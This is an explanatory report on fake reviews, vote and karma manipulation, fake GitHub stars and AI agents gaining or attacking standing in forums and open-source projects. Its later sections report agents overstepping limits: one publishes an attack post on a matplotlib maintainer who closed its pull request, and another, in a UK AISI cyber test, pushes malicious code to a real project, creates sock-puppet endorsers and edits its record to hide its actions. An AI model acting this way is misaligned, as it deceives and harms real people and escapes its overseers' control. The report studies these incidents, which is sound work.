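In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested 300 British adults on 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon and half from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers had studied real reviews and told the model to imitate their flaws, with a casual tone, uneven lengths and about five mistakes for every ten reviews. Participants classified 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as chance. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and too trusting of fake negative ones. Language models given the same task did no better,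 and tended to accept reviews as real.

Fifty reviews is a small sample, and the researchers assumed the Amazon reviews were authentic, though sellers may have paid for some. But people also struggle to spot fakes written by humans. When Gandhi and colleagues asked shoppers to identify products with bought reviews, reading the reviews did not make them more accurate, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

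Specialised detectors can do much better, at least on the kind of text they were trained on. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, generated 78,000 reviews with six language models and trained a detector on them. On reviews held back from this collection for testing, the detector achieved an F1 score of 99.98%, a measure that is high only if a detector finds most of the generated texts and raises few false alarms. The score dropped on Reddit posts, news and film reviews taken from RAID, a separate benchmark.

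The test reviews came from the same six models and the same set of prompts as the training reviews. A detector can do well on them by learning patterns specific to those models, which may not help it detect text from a different model or a different kind of text.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports similar losses for every type of detector it compares. It measures them in AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen generated text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 50%. Training a detector on one collection and testing it on another lowered its AUROC by 5 to 30 percentage points. The worst detector fell to 63%, though one based on the language model RoBERTa still reached 97%. A good detector can therefore work on new text, but its score on familiar text does not show whether it will.

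The detector in *Sem-Detect* (2026) caught 91% of AI-written academic peer reviews when they came from the models used in training. It caught 67% when the models were unfamiliar and 65% when the prompts were unfamiliar too. In these harder tests, at least 96% of the reviews it flagged were AI-written, so its main problem was missing AI-written reviews.

Anyone who uses a detector must also decide how many false accusations to accept. The detector in *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)* (2026) catches 81.4% of generated peer reviews when it is set to wrongly flag 5% of human ones. When it is set to wrongly flag 1%, it catches 54.6% overall and 28.4% of those written by the model Llama 3.1 70B.

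Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when generated text is rare. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 reviews are generated. At the stricter setting, the detector would catch about 164 of them and wrongly flag 97 of the 9,700 human reviews, so more than a third of its flags would be false. At the looser setting, two thirds would be false. Product reviews are probably even harder to classify because they are so short. The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues analysed averaged 30 words.

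Better software for detecting AI text also cannot establish that a review is fake, because some customers use AI to describe a real experience, perhaps in a language they don't write well. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, Amazon and Trustpilot allow this, while Yelp asks reviewers to write their own text. The reviews sold on Facebook were fake even when a person wrote every word. Hollenbeck told Nautilus, in *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, that paid reviewers have a strong incentive to sound authentic, which is why many detectors trained on text work badly on their reviews.

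### How many reviews are generated or fake

Most estimates of the share of reviews that are AI-generated come from companies that sell detection tools. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Pangram's chief executive, Spero (2025), reports that the company's detector flagged 909 of 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 Amazon bestsellers, or 3%. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others, and 93% carried the "Verified Purchase" label. The label shows that someone bought the product, but it would appear both on a review that a satisfied customer wrote with AI and on one written in exchange for a refund.

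The Transparency Company, which makes detection software, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. ABC News reports that the company judged nearly 14% likely to be fake, and was highly confident that 2.3 million, about 3%, were at least partly AI-generated. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) repeats a much higher estimate from the detection company Originality.ai, that up to 30% of Google reviews would be AI-generated in 2025.

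These figures cover different sites, and each depends on the error rate of its company's detector. The companies also gain customers if the problem looks serious. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the British government, which had no detector to sell. The study estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, but it counted human-written and generated fakes together, so it does not show how many were generated.

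Platforms have better data, including what Amazon calls "data signals that indicate patterns of abuse". They publish how many reviews they block or remove, but this count depends on enforcement as well as fraud. A site that removes 100,000 fake reviews still has about 11,000 if it caught 90% of all its fakes, and 400,000 if it caught 20%. The count may also include honest reviews removed by mistake. It can rise because fraud has increased or because the site has started looking harder, as Amazon did in March 2020.

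Sherry He and colleagues found that Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers, and 23% of the reviews of competing products. Some of those competitors may have bought reviews without the researchers noticing, or Amazon may have deleted honest reviews. The number of deletions doesn't show which explanation is right, or how long a fake review was visible. On average, Amazon took more than 100 days to delete a review, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less.

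A platform may also want its enforcement to look stricter than it is. In the 2024 model by Gandhi and colleagues, Amazon's most profitable policy would be to advertise strict enforcement and remove only enough fakes to make the claim credible. The 2025 version of *Misinformation and Mistrust* instead concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, though it finds that the platform has only a limited incentive to police them.

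### From marketplaces to institutions

These studies are about businesses, so applying them to employees or conference reviewers requires some inference, but the link between payoff and fraud should carry over. An employee with few awards or a recent poor performance review gains more from extra praise than a colleague who is already well regarded. The temptation should be greatest shortly before a decision on pay or promotion.

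The reward for fake reviews need not be money. Spero told ABC News that many generated reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to earn its "Elite" badge, which brings invitations to exclusive events. This is reputation farming, and employers offer much the same kind of reward. Workplace praise is also closer to a review on an open site than to one on Amazon, because the giver does not have to buy a $25 product first.

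Recruiting reviewers is much harder inside an institution. An Amazon seller can approach thousands of strangers, whereas an employee may have a few dozen colleagues who could plausibly praise the work. Colleagues' names appear on the awards they give, and others on the team often know whether the work was done, while a shopper can't check a stranger's experience of a product.

Colleagues in a small group may be reluctant to challenge one another's praise because they have to keep working together. On Amazon, disappointed customers eventually brought the inflated ratings down with one-star reviews, but colleagues can't do the same in a recognition scheme that accepts only praise.

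## How bots and early votes move karma and rankings

Fake reviews helped Amazon products climb the search results, and votes on a forum affect visibility even more directly. Reddit ranks posts by score and age, so an early upvote lifts a post above others of the same age. More people then see it, and some of them upvote it too. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) cites a rule of thumb that about 90% of a site's users only read, which leaves the other 10% to choose what everyone else sees.

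A simple model shows how much one early vote can matter. Suppose each upvote brings a post *v* extra readers, and a net share *p* of them upvote it. One vote then leads to *r* = *vp* further votes, which lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, a planted vote adds 1/(1 − *r*) votes to the score in total, including itself. With ten extra readers per vote, of whom 5% upvote, *r* is 0.5 and the planted vote adds two votes. If 9% upvote, it adds ten. Once *r* reaches 1, the post keeps rising until it runs out of readers or becomes too old. On a real forum, *v* and *p* change as a post moves, but the model explains why a single vote can greatly help a few posts while doing almost nothing for most.

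Votes can also influence later raters, who tend to follow the ratings they see. This is called herding, and it can happen even on a site that lists everything by date, where votes don't affect the order.

### One planted vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested for herding on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. They randomly assigned new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. According to UPI (2013), the experiment covered 101,281 comments. Random assignment made the groups equally good on average, so any later difference between them came from the planted vote. The site listed comments by age, so the vote could not move a comment up the page.

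A planted upvote made the first person who saw a comment 32% more likely to upvote it, and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. A planted downvote had no clear overall effect because some people added downvotes of their own while others upvoted the comment to correct its score, as one of the researchers explains in Taylor (2013), *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*.

The upvote might have worked by attracting different voters, such as people who upvote nearly everything. The researchers could check this because they had observed the same users many times. Taylor reports that planted votes drew more people into voting, but there was little sign that they drew a particular type. Within groups of similar users, the share of upvotes changed. The researchers concluded that seeing a vote had changed at least some people's opinions of the comment.

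On this site, it was easier to promote a comment with a fake vote than to attack one, the reverse of what happens with star ratings. Upvotes and downvotes count equally, so the difference came from how later voters reacted.

### The same test on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post and randomly chose to upvote it, downvote it or leave it alone. It waited up to an hour before voting. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. The experiments covered 93,019 posts and, by the paper's detailed count, 96,486 comments.

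The table compares average final scores with those of posts or comments that received no planted vote.

| | Order on the page | After one upvote | After one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | Age | 25% higher | No clear change |
| Reddit posts | Score and age | 11.0% higher | 5.2% lower |
| Reddit comments | Ratio of upvotes to downvotes | No significant change | 37.4% lower |

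The effects of downvotes lasted on Reddit, probably because fewer people saw the downvoted comments and could correct their scores. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments on a post by default, so in a long discussion a single downvote could hide a new comment. Glenski and Weninger suggest this explanation but could not check it because they had not recorded each comment's position on the page.

Averages are a rough guide because a few posts collect thousands of votes. At least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments received no votes at all. The planted upvote had its largest effect on high scores, as the model would predict. It made a post 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Statistical tests that are less sensitive to extreme scores showed differences from the untouched group in all four Reddit comparisons, including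 the one for upvoted comments.

Timing mattered less than the researchers expected. An upvote on a post worked almost as well after an hour as it did immediately, but the effect on comments faded after about half an hour. The Reddit experiment cannot separate the effect of herding from that of a better position, because a vote changed both the visible score and the ranking. Reddit users may not notice either influence. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

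The two programs cast about 129,000 votes in five months. The researchers checked from time to time that Reddit had not blocked their accounts or ignored the votes. They believed they had escaped detection because they voted at random, whereas vote spammers usually support one topic or one author. Someone who wants to promote a particular post can't vote entirely at random, but could hide a few useful votes among many pointless ones. Agents make those extra votes easy to cast. The same trick could work wherever votes set a ranking, including on leaderboards of AI models. Reddit has had more than a decade to improve its filters since the experiment, so a program this simple might not last as long today.

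### AI accounts that earned real votes

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts collected karma from real users, and the researchers did not plant any votes. A poster whose view has changed can award the persuasive commenter a "delta", which the forum counts beside the commenter's name.

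The anonymous draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a campaign that people designed and supervised throughout. Software selected posts that a language model could answer without recent knowledge and randomly assigned each to one of three methods. In the first, the model received only the post. In the "personalised" method, it also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their Reddit history. The third method used a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system generated 16 replies and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the chosen reply, and a semi-automated account posted it between ten minutes and three hours after the original post.

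According to the draft, 18% of personalised replies won a delta, compared with 17% of replies written from the post alone, 9% of replies from the specially trained model and 2.7% of human replies. The personalised method outperformed about 99% of individual users.

These percentages come from only 478 replies, because the team discarded posts that users later deleted. The final tally was 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is less than half the rate of the best method in the draft but nearly three times the human rate. The comparison favours the AI accounts in one respect, because they posted the best of 16 attempts, while the human figure includes every direct reply.

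According to the draft, the accounts earned more than 10,000 comment karma in total. 404 Media reported, in an article reposted by Administrata, that the team later told Reddit users the comments had received over 20,000 upvotes. That averages about 11 upvotes per comment.

Whether this counts as inflation depends on what karma is supposed to measure. The votes were real, and if karma measures how persuasive readers find someone, the accounts earned it. But readers may also take karma as a sign of honesty, and many of the comments were dishonest. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release. Of these, 43% claimed an identity such as a profession or ethnicity, and 65% appealed to personal experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*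 reported that one account described itself as a male survivor of statutory rape, another wrote "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. People who upvoted these comments may have been responding to the invented experience as much as to the argument.

According to the draft, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the account holder. A filter may react to an account's age or posting pattern, so the bans do not show that Reddit had recognised AI-written text, and they did not stop the experiment. If the other 13 accounts won nearly all the deltas, they averaged about ten each, which fits the range of 6 to 12 per account that Jaidka and Ahmed give.

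### The objections to the Zurich experiment

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was concerned about whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to other people, and whether the forum could do its job if they did not.

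The Decoder reports that the instructions also falsely told the models that users had "provided informed consent" and said there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. The university's ethics committee formally warned the project's leader but judged the risks minimal and did not try to prevent publication. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the researchers, who decided not to publish.

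The moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were. That method deceives nobody, but it cannot show how many votes an AI account would collect from people who think it is human. The Reddit voting experiments did not ask users for consent either. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), an earlier paper on random votes on Reddit posts, reports that the University of Notre Dame's review board approved the work and that Reddit had no part in it. One anonymous vote is a much smaller deception than an invented history of abuse, though the researchers cast tens of thousands of votes.

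### Moltbook's automatic comments

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, and Meta bought it in March. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from roughly Moltbook's first 40 days, when a timer triggered much of the activity.

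Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working in the background on its owner's computer. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" makes the agent go through a list of tasks every 30 minutes by default. When an owner installs Moltbook, its instructions tell the agent to add a task to that list, which is to download the latest checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. The checklist has the agent read the feed and perhaps comment or post. The agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent may comment again on a post it has already answered.

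A fault in the ranking made the repetition worse. Researchers at the security company Zenity Labs found posts that stayed at the top of Moltbook's "hot" list for more than 17 days, although the list was supposed to favour fresh material. Some posts had over 113,000 comments, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*. An agent that checks in every half hour visits 816 times in 17 days, so about 140 agents commenting on every visit could produce 113,000 comments.

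This inflation is accidental. A high comment count normally suggests that many participants found a post interesting, but here it could come from a small group of agents following a schedule. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model trained to recognise arguments and found that 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to what they were answering, which supports this reading. Half of the first comments arrived within 55 seconds.

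### Missing votes and impossible scores

Upvotes did not keep pace with comments. The post with the most comments in the 40-day data had a listed count of 99,463 but only two upvotes. The researchers could retrieve only 25,786 of those comments, so the counter may have been wrong. Across the site, 97.3% of comments had no upvotes.

Zenity attributes the gap to a fault in the voting system, which cancelled upvotes whenever a new vote arrived. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead point out that the checklist did not include upvoting until about 1 March, when a new version told agents to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy". In the four days of data that followed, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The missing instruction therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap, though a fault that erased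 votes could have hidden some of the increase.

Some early scores on Moltbook were far too high. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's first nine days, when it had 27,269 agents. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or nearly 27 per agent. Honest voting could not have produced that total if each agent had one vote per post.

An agent had published a likely method in a post called "The Scoreboard is Fake", which included working code to send 50 votes at once. The code exploited a race condition, a fault that appears when a system handles several requests at the same time. Before accepting a vote, a site has to check whether the agent has already voted. If 50 requests arrive together, all of them can pass the check before the site records any of the votes. Anyone who used this code to raise a score was inflating it deliberately, unlike the agents that commented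 on a timer.

The false scores can also mislead researchers. Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, scored on average six times as high as other posts. By their figures, the top four posts must hold more than half of the points that attack posts received. The higher average may therefore reflect a few rigged scores more than agents' preferences.

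In the 40-day data, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook had apparently removed the excess votes or the posts themselves.

### Karma in a few hands

The median agent in the 40-day data had 1 karma, and the mean was 29. The five agents with the most karma together held 551,000, about a sixth of the total, though they had written an average of only ten posts each. Zerhoudi and colleagues measure the inequality with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member has nearly everything. They report it as 0.935 in one place and 0.966 in another, both extremely high.

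The top agent had 235,000 karma from four posts. Even if all four had matched the highest recorded score, they would have earned only about 31,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that someone allocated the karma from outside. Agents may instead have kept karma from rigged votes after the votes disappeared from the posts. The data does not show which explanation is right.

Agents with high karma also received more attention. Those with more than 1,000 karma got a comment or an upvote on 96% of their posts, compared with 54% for all posts. Better writing could explain this difference, although post length was almost unrelated to upvotes, and karma was almost unrelated to how active an agent was.

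Downvotes did little to correct any of this. They amounted to 0.6% of the number of upvotes on posts, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10% to 20% of votes. The ten authors who produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Moltbook's agents rarely expressed any disagreement, while on the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, enough people disagreed with a planted downvote to cancel its effect.

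### How many participants, and who was in charge

The two research teams disagree about bulk accounts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names, identical posts and activity at the same times, in 3,734 agents (13.7% of the total). One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were "no bot farms", because almost every account on the social network X that had claimed an agent had claimed only one.

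That conclusion relies on each X account being a separate person, an assumption that a Sybil attack exploits. The X accounts also look disposable, since 71% had a default picture and no description, and the median number of followers was zero. Many casual users may have signed up to X just to try Moltbook, or a few people may have created accounts in bulk. A leaked database supports the second explanation for at least part of the site, since it linked 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 owners. Zenity's researchers found the limit of one agent per person trivial to evade.

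It is also unclear how much the agents did without human direction. Activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which Zhang, Mei and colleagues take as indirect evidence that people were directing most agents. But an agent running on a laptop could show the same pattern if its owner shut the laptop at night. Owners can tell an agent exactly what to publish, according to Zenity. Some accounts were probably plain scripts. The most active account that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined performed 58,995 actions, typically 0.012 seconds apart, far too fast for a language model to read and answer each post.

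Changes to Moltbook's instructions give the best evidence that many agents were following the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues dated six changes from archived copies and compared activity before and after each one. After Moltbook instructed agents in the checklist not to post "just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48%, without owners having to give new orders. The same revision changed other instructions, and there was no comparison group, so the fall may not be due to that sentence alone. A limit on what new agents could do cut their average first-day actions by 88%, but a limit works whether or not an agent pays attention to it.

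Early votes can also help someone reach agents. Zenity's researchers published posts containing a link and used several accounts and coordinated upvotes to make the posts visible initially. Within a week, more than 1,000 agents had followed the link. The researchers also varied the wording of their posts and found that stories about agents' own settings attracted the most interaction, so it is unclear how much the planted votes contributed.

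## Agents that build or attack standing in open-source projects

Accepting someone's code is a bigger decision than upvoting their post, because everyone who installs the software will run it. Open-source projects, most of them on GitHub, publish their code and let strangers propose changes. A contributor submits a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can inspect and discuss. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reviews it and either merges it into the shared version or closes it. Contributors who make useful changes over a long period may become maintainers themselves.

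Most projects have no single score for trust, so a maintainer who doesn't know a contributor can look at how many of the contributor's changes other projects have merged, how far back their public history goes, and whether anyone else in the discussion supports the change. People choosing software often look at a project's stars, which any GitHub user can give with one click. An agent can get changes merged by doing the work, a project's owner can buy stars, and anyone with a second account can use it to endorse their own code.

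### A record built in two weeks

The GitHub account "Kai Gritun" was created on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks, the AI agent using it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects, according to Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, which relays findings from the software-security company Socket. A press report reposted on longform.social counts 23 resulting commits across 22 projects, including the development tool Nx and a plug-in for the code checker ESLint. The agent discussed its changes with reviewers and revised them, and the code met the projects' standards.

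The agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting, citing its merged changes as credentials. It told one of them, Nolan Lawson, who works at Socket, that it was an AI, but did not say so on its GitHub profile or commercial website. Apostol writes that all this happened "without human intervention" but gives no evidence. The email to Lawson came from a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, which is consistent with either an agent running at someone's home or a person typing.

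Apostol compares the account's history with the early stages of the attack on xz-utils, a compression tool. In that attack, discovered in 2024, someone spent about two years making useful contributions, became a maintainer and then hid a backdoor in the software. Kai Gritun built trust in a similar way, but within days. It sold consulting, and nobody has reported malicious code in its changes.

### Whether useful work can be manipulation

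The projects that merged Kai Gritun's changes got working code. Students and job seekers also contribute to open-source projects to get noticed, and few people would call that cheating. If a merge count measures the ability to write small fixes that maintainers accept, Kai Gritun's count was not inflated.

But people infer more than that from a contributor's record. A record that took months to build also showed that someone cared enough about the software to keep working on it, and probably that a person would be around to answer for mistakes. Two weeks of automated pull requests show neither, but the account didn't disclose that it was an AI, which encouraged maintainers to assume both.

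A contributor can also reach a high merge count by submitting many changes, even if most are rejected. If each of Kai Gritun's 23 commits came from a separate pull request, its acceptance rate was about 22%. A programmer who has eight of ten changes accepted has a rate of 80%, but only about a third as many merges as the agent. Ranking by acceptance rate would put the programmer first, though an agent could then improve its rate by submitting only trivial corrections. Submitting many changes also makes more work for the maintainers, who have to review even the ones they reject.

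Doing useful work to gain standing is not manipulation in itself. It becomes misleading when the contributor presents the record of that work as evidence of something the work didn't require, such as long commitment or a person who takes responsibility.

Disclosure matters more here than the amount of AI assistance. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a maintainer of software for the Perl programming language describes reviewing and merging 575 AI-assisted pull requests across 20 projects, more than five times as many as Kai Gritun opened. However, the maintainer was already responsible for the software and explained publicly how the changes came about, so users know who is accountable if a change fails.

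Copying someone else's work is a clearer case of inflation, because the credit it earns is not evidence of the copier's ability. The open-source project for OpenClaw, the program that ran many of Moltbook's agents, gave contributors badges showing how many of their changes it had merged. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that some people duplicated other contributors' pull requests to earn merges and look more credible.

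OpenClaw's maintainers now give more weight to evidence about the change itself, such as test screenshots, an explanation of the contributor's thinking, and the transcript of their conversation with the AI agent that wrote the code. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, says "Nobody cares if you wrote the code or not", as long as the contributor has thought about the feature. An agent can also produce a plausible explanation, so this evidence is most useful when a reviewer has time to check it. Other projects require an existing member to vouch for newcomers, or limit how much newcomers can submit.

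### How researchers found millions of suspected fake stars

Stars are easier to fake than merges because no maintainer has to approve a star. A project's star count is only moderately related to how much people use it. But programmers rely on stars when choosing software, and some investors use them to judge start-ups. Sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. Some GitHub users trade stars with one another, and the company behind the database OceanBase once offered gifts for them. GitHub's rules forbid all three practices.

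*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) introduces StarScout, a program that looks for suspected fake stars, and applies it to a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contained 326 million stars. StarScout flags accounts that star one project and do almost nothing else. It also flags groups of at least 50 accounts if at least half of the group stars the same project within 30 days, and this happens on ten or more projects. A seller's accounts tend to produce this second pattern because the seller has promised each customer a batch of stars by a certain date.

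Both patterns can implicate innocent people. A real newcomer may star one project and never return, and fake accounts star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore concluded that a project had run a campaign only if it met two conditions. In at least one month, it had to receive more than 50 suspected fake stars, and these had to be over half of its new stars that month. Suspected fakes also had to make up more than 10% of all its stars.

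StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars, of which 3.81 million remained after the stricter test. These came from 301,000 accounts and went to 18,617 projects, an average of about 205 fake stars per project and 13 per account.

Outsiders can't check directly whether a star is fake, so the researchers tested StarScout in two other ways. First, they checked it against a malware campaign that others had already identified, and it had flagged 81% of the campaign's 847 projects. Second, they checked how many flagged projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub. For projects, the figure was about 90%, compared with 5% of randomly chosen projects with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. These gaps suggest that StarScout mostly found real abuse, but GitHub may have removed many of the projects for malware or piracy, so their removal doesn't prove that the stars were fake.

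Suspected fake stars never made up more than about 1% of GitHub's stars in any month, but they were concentrated on small projects. In July 2024, nearly 17% of projects that received 50 or more stars had run a fake-star campaign. The archive ends before agents such as Kai Gritun appeared, and starring a project does not require a language model. But agents could make the accounts more convincing. About 15% of the campaign accounts also uploaded code and created projects, and the researchers could not always tell whether these accounts belonged to real people.

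### What the stars promoted, and for how long

The archive keeps the names of deleted projects but not their contents. Many names advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Projects with similar names that were still online contained malware, so Hao He and colleagues infer that most of the deleted ones did too. One surviving example had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. It looked like a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

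Of the surviving projects the researchers read, 23% were spam or phishing, 17% were AI projects and 13% involved blockchains. Few campaigns reached a wide audience. Only 78 of the projects appeared on GitHub's "Trending" page, according to an archive that covers five programming languages. About 229, which may include some of those 78, had published packages that other programmers could install, but no other package depended on about 70% of those packages.

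The researchers tracked projects from month to month to find out whether fake stars attract real ones. The table shows the change in real stars associated with a 1% increase in each kind of star.

| | Next month | Month after | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| 1% more fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

By these estimates, a project that doubled its fake stars in one month would get about 5% more real stars in the next, while one that doubled its real stars would get about 29% more. The benefit of fake stars disappears in less than two months, and the effect then becomes slightly negative. Ratings of products on Amazon followed a similar pattern, rising briefly and then falling below where they started.

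The star figures are correlations. An inexperienced owner may both buy stars and run a project that people lose interest in, in which case the purchase did not cause the later decline. The analysis also needs several months of data for each project, but 84% of the projects with campaigns were active for less than ten days, so it mostly describes owners who wanted lasting popularity. Someone who distributes malware needs the stars to impress visitors only until GitHub removes the project.

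### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

A contributor can also put pressure on the person who decides whether to accept a change. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison recounts that the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the pull request.

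Shambaugh gives two reasons for the decision in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions because reviewing them takes up volunteers' time. Shambaugh had also set the task aside to help new programmers learn how to contribute. Writing up the task had taken longer than making the change would have, and an agent would gain nothing from the lesson.

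The agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and linked to it in the discussion of the pull request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh as saying that the post alleged discrimination and prejudice and used personal information the agent had found online. The post could lower the standing of Shambaugh, who had refused the contribution, though it did not improve the agent's own record.

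The pressure didn't get the code merged. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone. But about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. This is the impression of one party to the dispute. Still, a maintainer who expects public attacks might approve a doubtful change to avoid one, or stop reviewing altogether.

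Ars Technica, a technology news site, also published an article about the dispute with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Anyone who later looked up Shambaugh could have found both the agent's accusations and the invented quotations.

### Who was responsible for the post

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the post appeared and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. Most of the operator's instructions were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh examined this account in a later post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026).

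The operator also published what was said to be the agent's "soul" file, the instructions that define an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" for when the agent was right. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and it included the line "Don't be an asshole". An OpenClaw agent can edit this file itself, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added.

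Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The pull request, the post and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them by hand.

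These odds are a personal judgement. The speed shows that software wrote the text, but the operator could have asked for it in a short message. Nobody outside has verified the operator's account or the file, and the operator had a reason to play down any involvement. Even by their own account, the operator set up an agent to answer maintainers without supervision and left it running for days after it had attacked one.

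### Invented reviewers in a security test

In July 2026, an agent created its own supporters during a cybersecurity challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The challenge took place inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

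In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code to a public project unrelated to the test, wrongly expecting this to help it complete the challenge. It researched the maintainers and created several false identities. Gooding writes in *UK Cyber Test* that after a member of the public questioned the change, the agent used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed it and found it safe. These sock puppets were a case of instrumental inflation, since nobody had asked the agent to make its code look popular.

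*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent also defended itself, telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." It edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the proposed change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The false endorsement failed because people examined the code. The member of the public suspected it was malicious and tested it in an isolated environment before warning the maintainer. That test gave the maintainer evidence that didn't depend on how many accounts supported the change or who owned them. But not every project has someone willing to test suspicious code, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

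The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, including the most serious, an error in the instructions ruled out the intended starting point, so the agent had reason to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

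Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. These figures do not measure how often agents invent supporters.

### Whether the agent knew the maintainer was real

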